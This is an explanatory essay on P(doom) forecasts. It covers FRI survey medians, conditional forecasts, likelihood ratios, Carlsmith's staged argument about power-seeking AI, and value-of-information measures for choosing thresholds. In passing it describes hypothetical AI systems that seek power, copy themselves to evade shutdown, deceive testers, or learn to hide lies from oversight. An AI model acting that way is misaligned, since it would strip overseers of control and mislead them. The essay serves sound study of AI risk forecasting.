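# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe: how a P(doom) estimate should change when a stated threshold is or is not reached

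## What P(doom) and a conditional forecast mean

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or something close to it. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. A conditional forecast is an estimate of the probability of that catastrophe assuming some earlier event happens, such as AI systems reaching a certain level of ability by 2030. Someone who writes down such forecasts in advance commits to how much their P(doom) will change once they learn whether the event happened, and other people can hold them to it.

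Published P(doom) estimates cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. That seems fair, but simple arithmetic can still show whether one person's guesses are consistent with each other.

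### Outcome, time limit and assumptions

Many of these people are answering different questions. Scribner notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers did not intend) took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. Someone who accepted his guess and put the chance of takeover at 20% would put the chance of extinction by that route at 5%. She could truthfully give either number as her P(doom), depending on which outcome she counted as doom.

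Reports of a forecast can also omit or change its time limit. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). This is a good forecast by the standards of such statements because it gives a specific outcome (everyone dead), a time limit (September 2036) and a minimum probability rather than a best guess. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, the view is his own and not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, the summary above the article gives the time limit as "this decade", but the article itself has "within the next decade". If a 10% risk were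 spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubles his claim. His own figure for 2030 is presumably lower still, because he is worried about future systems.

A forecaster may also be assuming something about how AI will develop. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs structured forecasting studies, states such assumptions explicitly in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, FRI surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and members of the public. It asked them for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave one set of forecasts for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable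 assistant to human workers, and another for a world of rapid progress by 2030, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

FRI had asked about a catastrophe of the same size in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, without assuming anything about progress. It also asked about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar, writing with the institute, published the medians and cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated superforecasters over such a long period.

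| Forecasters (median) | Assumption | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026 | slow AI progress | more than 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | rapid AI progress | more than 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | none | more than 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | none | more than 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
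| Experts, 2022 | none | fewer than 5,000 survive | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | none | fewer than 5,000 survive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 2022 superforecasters' figure for a catastrophe is about two hundred times higher by 2100 than by 2030. The 2022 experts' figure for 2100 is 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 3% for the death of almost everyone. The 2026 experts' figure for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The 12% from 2022 and the 10% from 2026 don't show that experts have become a little less worried, because the two groups were recruited for different studies and the 10% assumes rapid progress, so it is not the 2026 panel's overall P(doom).

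Some well-known estimates differ in both respects. Toby Ord's 10% covers the period to 2120 and includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive it. Joe Carlsmith's 5%, which he estimated stage by stage, covers only the period to 2070.

A P(doom) estimate can change greatly depending on which outcomes it counts and how long a period it covers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the skeptics' 0.12%. When FRI widened the outcome to include major declines in population and very low well-being, and extended the period to a thousand years, the medians became 40%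 for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. Because both things changed together, we can't tell exactly how much each contributed to the convergence, but the longer period clearly explains a good deal of it. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median date was 2450.

### The notation, and the rule that connects the estimates

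Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until 2100. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* therefore argues for conditional forecasts. Its reasoning is that markets cannot converge on decent forecasts of very long-run questions, so people need other ways to get forecasts and models from those who are well informed. A conditional forecast does this by tying the distant question to a nearer one.

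The notation here follows McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study that asked experts which events would change their minds about AI risk. They call the far-off outcome the "ultimate question", or U. In their study U meant that the human population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The letter C stands for the nearer event, here called a threshold, which needs a definition and a deadline of its own. Four probabilities matter:

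- P(U) is the forecaster's estimate of the ultimate outcome today. If U is doom, this is her P(doom).
- P(C) is her probability that the threshold will be reached by its deadline.
- P(U|C), read "the probability of U given C", is her estimate of U on the assumption that the threshold is reached in time.
- P(U|not C) is her estimate of U on the assumption that the deadline passes without it.

C can be evidence about U without causing it, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but does not cause one. McCaslin and colleagues were therefore right to allow both causal and non-causal links.

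The four numbers are not free to take any values. Every possible future either contains C or does not, so P(U) has to be the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how probable each kind of future is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

This is the law of total probability. A forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used it to estimate the chance that AI causes a million deaths. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at about 70% if it arrives and 20% if it does not, for instance through AI-powered war. That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, which matches the highest of the group's individual forecasts, which range from 1% to 40%. Anyone who disagrees with the result can identify which input they dispute. The inputs also imply that the estimate should fall by half, from 40%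 to 20%, if ten years pass without superintelligence.

The last point holds generally. A weighted average lies between the things it averages. So if P(U|C) is above P(U), then P(U|not C) must be below it, as long as C is neither certain nor impossible. A person who says that a certain event would make her more worried, and that its failure to happen would tell her nothing, has contradicted herself. The failure may tell her very little, if she never thought the event likely, but it cannot tell her exactly nothing. Moving the terms of the formula around shows how the two updates balance:

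P(C) × [P(U|C) − P(U)] = P(not C) × [P(U) − P(U|not C)]

The possible rise in P(doom), multiplied by its probability, equals the possible fall multiplied by its probability. This is called conservation of expected evidence. A coherent forecaster therefore cannot expect their estimate to rise on average. A forecaster who says 10% today but expects, on average, to say 15% next year should say 15% now.

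The rule applies to one person's beliefs at one time, so group medians can break it without anyone having made a mistake. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labor, had arisen by 2070. Hadshar reports that under that assumption the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A single person who held both of the superforecasters' numbers could not put the probability of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%, because the AGI futures alone would then contribute more than her total of 0.225%. But the two medians may come from different forecasters, so it would be a mistake to infer from them what superforecasters believe about AGI. The two questions also defined extinction slightly differently, and 21 experts answered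 one while 23 answered the other.

### A running example

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 with probability 10%. She picks a threshold with a deadline at the end of 2030. It might be a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system can copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown. She gives the threshold a 30% chance, and says that reaching it would raise her estimate of extinction to 20%. The numbers are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic:

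P(U) = 10%, P(C) = 30%, P(U|C) = 20%

She has not said how likely extinction would be if the deadline passed without the threshold being reached, but her other estimates determine the answer. They imply that, out of 1,000 equally probable futures, 100 end in extinction. The threshold is reached in 300, and a fifth of those, 60, end in extinction. The other 40 extinctions must be among the 700 futures in which the threshold is not reached, so P(U|not C) = 40/700, or about 5.7%.

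Her estimate has a 30% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and a 70% chance of falling by about 4.3. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 3 points in each direction, so the expected change is zero. The rise is larger because it is less likely. If she had given the threshold only a 5% chance of being reached, with the same 10-point rise if it was, missing it would have lowered her estimate from 10% to about 9.5%, a barely noticeable change.

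The same picture shows when estimates are inconsistent. Suppose she had said that reaching the threshold would raise her P(doom) to 50%. Half of the 300 futures that reach it would then end in extinction, which makes 150, but she allowed for only 100 extinctions in total. To be consistent, she would have to change at least one estimate by raising her current P(doom), lowering the probability of reaching the threshold, or lowering the probability of extinction if it is reached. With P(U) at 10% and P(C) at 30%, P(U|C) can be at most one third.

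### The same updates as odds

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the threshold is reached, the forecaster raises her probability to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), which multiplies her odds by 2.25. If the deadline passes without the threshold being reached, she lowers her probability to 5.7%, or odds of about 0.061, which multiplies her original odds by about 0.55.

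Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if U is coming, divided by how probable it is if U is not. The 1,000 futures supply both parts. Of the 100 that end in extinction, 60 contain the threshold, which is 60%. Of the 900 that do not, 240 contain it, or 26.7%. Dividing 60% by 26.7% gives 2.25. For a missed deadline the figures are 40% and 73.3%, which gives 0.55. Bayes' theorem, in the form most useful here, is just this multiplication:

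odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The forecaster could also describe her update without odds, by saying that reaching the threshold doubles her estimate. This factor of 2 is the relative risk, P(U|C) divided by P(U), which McCaslin and colleagues use to show how far experts would update. But it does not carry over well from one person to another. Someone who starts at 50% and doubles her estimate arrives at certainty, which is absurd for evidence this modest. Applying the likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead takes her from even odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Someone who starts at 1% goes to 2% by doubling and to 2.2% with the likelihood ratio, so the two methods nearly agree for small probabilities. But relative risk can give impossible results even at moderate probabilities. The experts in *Conditional Trees* had an average P(U) of 17%, and from there any relative risk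 above 5.9 would lead to a probability of more than 100%.

Two people may assign different likelihood ratios to the same threshold, and often this is their main disagreement. Stating their ratios helps them locate the disagreement, because the ratio depends on how often the threshold would be reached in futures without extinction, which is easy to neglect. In the example, that probability is 26.7%. If it were 60%, the same as in futures that end in extinction, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the forecaster should stay at 10% after the threshold is reached, however frightening the event was.

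## Breaking the estimate into stages

The forecaster in the running example said that reaching her threshold would take her from 10% to 20%, but she gave no reason for the 20%. To work it out, she has to know which part of her estimate the threshold bears on. The simplest way to separate the parts is to split the estimate in two:

P(U) = P(advanced AI arrives by some date) × P(U | it arrives)

This version ignores catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, so it suits people who think those add little.

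Two people can share a P(doom) of 10% but disagree about how likely advanced AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Alice thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the forecast period and would then have a 20% chance of causing extinction. Bob puts these probabilities at 12.5% and 80%. If advanced AI arrives, Alice should raise her P(doom) to 20% and Bob should raise his to 80%, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.25 and 36. If researchers instead found a method that halved the danger from advanced AI, both should lower their estimates to 5%. Knowing only that someone's P(doom) is 10% is therefore not always enough to work out how an observation should change it.

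### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six stages to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Like Ord, he includes catastrophes that destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and have enough strategic awareness to understand what they would gain from power over people. Systems have advanced capabilities if they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

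Good Judgment, a forecasting organization, later asked superforecasters how likely the same premises were, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it being true, so multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the probability that all the premises are true.

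| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
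| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The two columns are close after four premises, at 14% and 10%, but they differ on the last two. Given that misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's last two numbers imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply 2%. All of these numbers are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%.

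Suppose somebody builds an APS system tomorrow, cheaply enough for others to follow. The first premise goes from 65% to certain, and Carlsmith's product rises from 5.1% to 5.1%/0.65, or about 7.9%. Making a stage certain divides the estimate by that stage's old probability. Carlsmith already thought this stage likely, so even such a large event multiplies his estimate by only about 1.5.

The 7.9% assumes that the probabilities of the other five premises stay fixed. Carlsmith's probabilities for them already assume that APS systems are feasible, so learning only that they are feasible gives him no reason to change them. But people will also learn when the systems arrived, who built them and how they behave. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise rests partly on the thought that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems arrive in five years,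 that reason mostly disappears. His numbers average over early and late arrivals. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 12% after an early arrival and 3.8% after a late one. The average is still 7.9%, but someone who has seen an early arrival should use 12%.

One observation can also make one stage more likely and another less likely. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak AI systems try to deceive people or break out of a test environment, and people catch and correct them. He considers these important evidence that safe systems are hard to build, which raises the third premise, but also a reason to doubt the fourth, because people may respond in time. Suppose a warning shot raises the third premise from 40% to 60%. If the response lowers the fourth from 65% to 50%, the product rises to 5.9%. If a stronger response lowers the fourth to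 40%, the product falls to 4.7%. Whether the estimate rises or falls therefore depends on how companies and governments react. Carlsmith is not very hopeful that they will react well, partly because a developer who penalizes an AI system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get caught.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. He later explained that he had reconsidered the 7.9%, which implied that he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine if he were faced with machines that outstrip humans in science, strategy and persuasion. He realized he would be much more frightened than that. If he kept his 65% for the first premise, his conditional estimate would have to be above 15% for his overall estimate to exceed 10%.

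### Whether more stages mean a lower number

Multiplying six numbers below one gives a small number, and some critics think this makes staged estimates too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Six stages with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of 1.6%, so a forecaster can reach a number like Silver's without thinking that any single stage is especially hard.

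Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of the main mistake, which is to judge a late stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, Trump was a stronger candidate after winning the early primaries than he was in August 2015. In Carlsmith's argument, this mistake is easiest to make at the fifth premise, because forecasters have to imagine a world where people have already mishandled the warnings and AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. If the superforecasters imagined today's institutions dealing with their first serious AI incident, their 5% is too low. But they may have imagined the right world and still expected it to recover. By Carlsmith's figures, a trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

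People may also avoid giving probabilities close to 100%, in which case every extra stage lowers the product, even if that stage is nearly certain. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that adding ten irrelevant conditions, each given 99% out of modesty, reduces the estimate to about 90% of its original value. Ten conditions at 90% each would reduce it to about 35% of the original.

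The superforecasters' answers show some sign of bias. Carlsmith reports that they put the whole chain at 1% when they estimated it directly, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians. But multiplying medians can give a lower figure than most people's own answers imply. Suppose three people judge two premises. One answers 100% and 10%, another 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, yet two of the three people give the conclusion 10%. This problem doesn't arise with a single person's answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. He may have included routes outside the six premises in the 65%, so this gap doesn't prove a bias either.

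Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but he argues that merging the stages is also risky, because some outcomes require many things to happen and a person who estimates such an outcome in one step can overlook how many. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that he does not think giving up on splitting claims is a solution. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

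*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how listing many alternative ways for something to happen can push an estimate up. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 1% each give a total of about 10%, and ten at 5% each give 40%. Few people could say with confidence whether an unfamiliar route deserves 1% or 5%. Listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive has a similar effect. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls 5% much too low, and he thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to happen. If it requires six, and each has a 65% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 92%. A forecaster who gets 5% one way and 92% the other should recheck the moderate-sounding numbers that largely determined both results before she updates on anything.

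Carlsmith also replies that his product is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if some of his premises are false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or deploy an unsafe one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He is right to count them, but the product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and they may be too high.

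Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of its leading defenses establishes one. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report some years earlier, he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with this figure lowers the product from 5.1% to about 0.013%. So Carlsmith and Thorstad would learn much more from evidence about whether AI systems tend to seek power than from another advance in capabilities.

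### Routes with and without a visible catastrophe

If a chain of premises leaves out some routes to doom, a threshold on that chain can't tell a forecaster much about them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the routes by whether they pass through a civilization-scale catastrophe:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

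Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which recovery is impossible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last need not begin with a disaster. People and institutions may hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people would challenge a decision or take it back. People could stay healthy and prosperous and keep their formal authority after losing any real influence. The loss counts as existential only if it is permanent, with no realistic way to reverse it.

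They give no probabilities, so these numbers are invented. A forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a civilization-scale catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe would have a 30% chance of leading to an existential outcome. Together these contribute 6 percentage points to her P(doom). She gives an existential outcome a 5% chance in the 80% of futures without a catastrophe, which adds 4 points and brings the total to 10%.

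Then she learns of new safeguards and lowers her chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The first term falls from 6 points to 3, but the second rises from 4 to 4.5 because she now thinks a future without a catastrophe is more likely. Her total falls from 10% to 7.5%. If she had forgotten the second term and attributed the whole 10% to futures with a catastrophe, she would have halved it to 5%. Even if she became certain that no catastrophe would happen, her total should still be 5%, because that is the chance of doom she assigns to futures without one.

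Carlsmith's premises largely miss this second kind of route, since the fourth requires a trillion dollars of damage. He does say that misaligned AI systems might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services. He also says that they might behave well long after deployment, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. A threshold like "AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2040" would therefore be a good test of his fourth premise but a poor test of whether people are gradually losing control. It would still provide some evidence of gradual loss of control because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, the routes can interact, and a catastrophe might speed up that loss.

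How much the second term matters depends on what the forecaster means by doom. If she means literal extinction, as in the running example, the term is probably small, because it is hard to see how everyone could die without a catastrophe happening first. If she also counts permanent loss of control, the term may make up most of her estimate, and she will need different thresholds for it.

### Predictable updating

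Once an estimate has stages, a forecaster can ask which way it will probably move next. Carlsmith calls such foreseeable changes predictable updating. A rational forecaster can predict the likely direction of her next update, provided that the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. The forecaster in the running example had a 70% chance of lowering her estimate, but she had no reason to lower it in advance because a less likely, larger increase balanced the likely decrease.

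The rule limits how far she can expect her estimate to climb. In Carlsmith's example, someone at 1% should give less than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%. At 1%, 100 of 10,000 equally probable futures end in doom. If her estimate reaches 2% at some point in 5,000 of them, and that 2% is accurate, then 100 of those 5,000 end in doom. Those are all the futures that end in doom, so the other 5,000 must be safe, and in those she would have to end up at exactly zero. Hardly anyone expects to become that certain, so her chance of reaching 2% must be below half. The same reasoning gives her less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x.

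This matters most for people with extreme estimates. Thorstad's answers in his review came to about 0.00002%, or one in five million. He should therefore give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that his estimate will ever reach 0.2%, which most people who worry about AI would still consider very low. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. If Yampolskiy means his 99.99% literally, he should give at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 99%.

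Carlsmith also claims that a person who expects advanced AI may reasonably expect to grow more worried before the danger resolves. He credits the idea to Katja Grace, who compared it to a boat trip. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. There is an 80% chance that they pass that point without seeing a sign, which raises their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they see the sign and their estimate drops to zero. The expected change is zero, because an 80% chance of a 2-point rise balances a 20% chance of an 8-point fall.

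Carlsmith's 2021 numbers also make a small increase more likely than a larger decrease. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, which would raise his 5.1% estimate of catastrophe by 2.8 points, and a 35% chance that they would not, which would reduce it to zero. He should therefore have thought it more likely than not that he would become more worried, while still believing that humanity would probably avoid catastrophe.

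But this result depends on the order of the evidence. The passengers learn whether there is a waterfall before they learn how big it is. Suppose instead that they can also hear its size from a mile away, and that 60% of the harmless waterfalls are clearly small while none of the deadly ones are. Out of 1,000 trips, 200 have no waterfall and 432 have one that is clearly small. The other 368 trips include all 80 deaths, so on those the estimate rises to about 22%. The passengers are now more likely to become less worried (63%) than more worried (37%). For AI, Carlsmith's claim therefore holds if people find out that advanced AI is coming well before they can tell whether it is dangerous. If safety research produces convincing answers early, most people should expect to become less worried. Carlsmith thinks that some clues will come early, and that the order is an open question.

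Even when the claim holds, it justifies only a limited rise in P(doom). Someone who gives advanced AI more than a 50% chance of arriving can't double her P(doom) just because it arrives, since raising that probability to 100% multiplies her estimate by less than two. If she goes from 5% to 20% after seeing an impressive new model, she has also changed her mind about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and she should be able to say what evidence changed it.

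Some changes in an estimate may not be responses to evidence. Carlsmith says that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A person whose estimate is really 1% should give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 10%, so anyone who expects their estimate to rise from 1% to 10% every few weeks does not really believe 1%. The average of their estimates over several weeks is probably a better guide to what they believe, and a better starting point for a conditional forecast.

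These limits apply to what a forecaster should expect, and they are no reason to defend an old estimate that now looks wrong. By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his 5% estimate had less than a 50% chance of ever doubling, but it more than doubled soon afterwards. He says that new evidence may have justified the increase, but that he may also simply have been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops" and correct the number.

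## Choosing a threshold that would change the estimate

A forecaster needs a threshold that could plausibly be reached or missed, and either result should noticeably change her P(doom). Most future events that affect some stage of her estimate would make poor thresholds. Some would greatly alarm her but almost certainly won't happen, and others probably will happen but are already included in her estimate.

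These two requirements often conflict. The experts whom McCaslin and colleagues surveyed gave a 66% chance that, by 2030, a costly incident would lead developers or other specialists to conclude that a top lab's AI had behaved deceptively. On average, they said such an incident would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by only 1.1. The study's superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would respond ineffectively. On average, they said that outcome would multiply their estimates by 23. To compare events like these, a forecaster needs a measure that combines the probability of an update with its size.

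### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues use a measure called the value of information (VOI). It is the average distance between what a forecaster believes about U now and what she would believe after learning whether C happened. For the distance they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in statistics. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* interprets it as the extra surprise that people should expect if they keep using old probabilities when better-informed ones are correct. For a yes-or-no question the formula is:

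D(new, old) = new × log₂(new/old) + (1 − new) × log₂[(1 − new)/(1 − old)]

Here "old" is P(U) today and "new" is the revised estimate. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. D is zero if the estimate stays where it was, and doubling the size of a change more than doubles D. The forecaster calculates it for both possible answers and averages the two by their probabilities:

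VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* calls the same quantity the mutual information between U and C, which is zero only if U and C are unrelated.

A VOI in bits is hard to interpret on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the maximum, which is the information the forecaster would expect to gain from learning the answer to U itself. Someone at 10% has a 10% chance of learning that extinction is coming, which is worth log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, and a 90% chance of learning that it is not, which is worth log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The weighted average is 0.469 bits. This is the entropy of U, a common measure of uncertainty. VOI divided by this entropy gives the percent of maximum.

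In the running example, the threshold has a 30% chance of being reached, and reaching it would raise the forecaster's P(doom) from 10% to 20%. This is a divergence of 0.064 bits, and *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis in a Bayesian Network* gives the same figure for that change. If the deadline passes without the threshold being reached, her estimate falls to 5.7%, a divergence of 0.017 bits. Her VOI is therefore 0.3 × 0.064 + 0.7 × 0.017 = 0.031 bits, or about 6.7% of the maximum. More than a third of it comes from the case where the threshold isn't reached, which produces a smaller update but is more likely.

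The table compares this threshold with four others that she might have chosen, all starting from a P(doom) of 10%.

| Threshold | Chance it happens | P(doom) if it happens | P(doom) if it does not | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Same rise, but less likely | 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Very alarming and very unlikely | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
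| Nearly certain, and necessary for doom | 95% | 10.5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Less likely, and necessary for doom | 30% | 33.3% | 0% | 41% |

An event that is 95% likely can't raise her estimate above 10.5%. The event that would take her to 90% scores nearly as well as the running example, but almost all of its value comes from the 1% chance that it happens. She would spend years watching for it and most likely finish at 9.2%. Its score also depends on her getting the 1% right. If the true chance is 0.2%, about four fifths of the value disappears. People are not good at telling such small probabilities apart, so when two thresholds have similar scores, the one with the more moderate probability seems better.

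Percent of maximum also allows comparisons between people with very different estimates. Someone whose P(doom) is 0.1% could learn at most 0.011 bits about whether catastrophe will happen, about a fortieth of what someone at 10% could learn. Measured in bits, every threshold would look almost uninformative to her. The percentage corrects for this, but it can make small changes sound large. A threshold could give her a quarter of the maximum and still, most of the time, only lower her estimate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

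A high score isn't useful if the threshold includes part of the outcome being forecast. "AI causes human extinction and the stock market falls" would score well but give no advance warning. *The promise of conditional forecasting* therefore rules out thresholds whose criteria overlap with those of U. VOI in this sense also concerns only beliefs. An official who would fund the same safeguards whether the estimate was 5.7% or 20% gets no practical benefit from learning which is right.

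### Learning something and becoming less certain

VOI equals the reduction in the forecaster's uncertainty when averaged over both possible answers, but the two can differ greatly for either answer alone. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the divergence for a threshold that is reached with the resulting fall in entropy.

In the running example, the forecaster starts with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about extinction. If the threshold is reached, her estimate moves to 20%, which is closer to an even chance, so her uncertainty rises to 0.722 bits. If it is not reached, her uncertainty falls to 0.316 bits. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.438 bits, which is 0.031 bits less than she started with and matches her VOI. So she should expect to become slightly more certain, but she has a 30% chance of becoming much less certain. If the footnote's equation were right,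 her uncertainty would fall by 0.064 bits, the divergence, when the threshold is reached. It actually rises by 0.253 bits.

Entropy is also a poor measure of how much a single piece of news changes an estimate. Estimates of 20% and 80% have the same entropy, since both give odds of four to one on one of the answers. But a move from 10% to 80% has a divergence of about 1.97 bits, some 30 times that of a move from 10% to 20%. The published ratings average over both answers, so the slip in the footnote doesn't affect them.

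Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, describes getting into a similar muddle and resolves it with a 1956 paper by the statistician Lindley. A surprising result can leave a researcher less certain than she was before the experiment. But she thought such results improbable, so they get little weight when she averages over the possible results, and by her own probabilities an experiment never increases her uncertainty on average. Gureckis points out that this guarantee holds only if the averages use her probabilities. If her starting beliefs fit the world badly, she may repeatedly become less certain.

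The same goes for VOI, which measures how much a forecaster *expects* to learn. If she gives a threshold a 30% chance of being reached when the real chance is 3%, she will overrate the threshold, and calculating VOI correctly will not reveal the mistake.

### How the conditional-trees study found its thresholds

McCaslin and colleagues began with hour-long interviews of 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees gave their P(U), then brainstormed events that would raise it most and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030. They picked the best event, re-estimated P(U) assuming it happened, and then moved on to later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions. They found their experts partly through personal recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the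 chance of extinction above 10%, so the group does not represent AI experts in general.

The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely, less dramatic ones. They suspected that their technique had encouraged this, and they regretted not asking how likely each event was. P(C) is one of the two factors that determine VOI, and an interviewee who never states it can easily choose a threshold like the 1% one in the table above.

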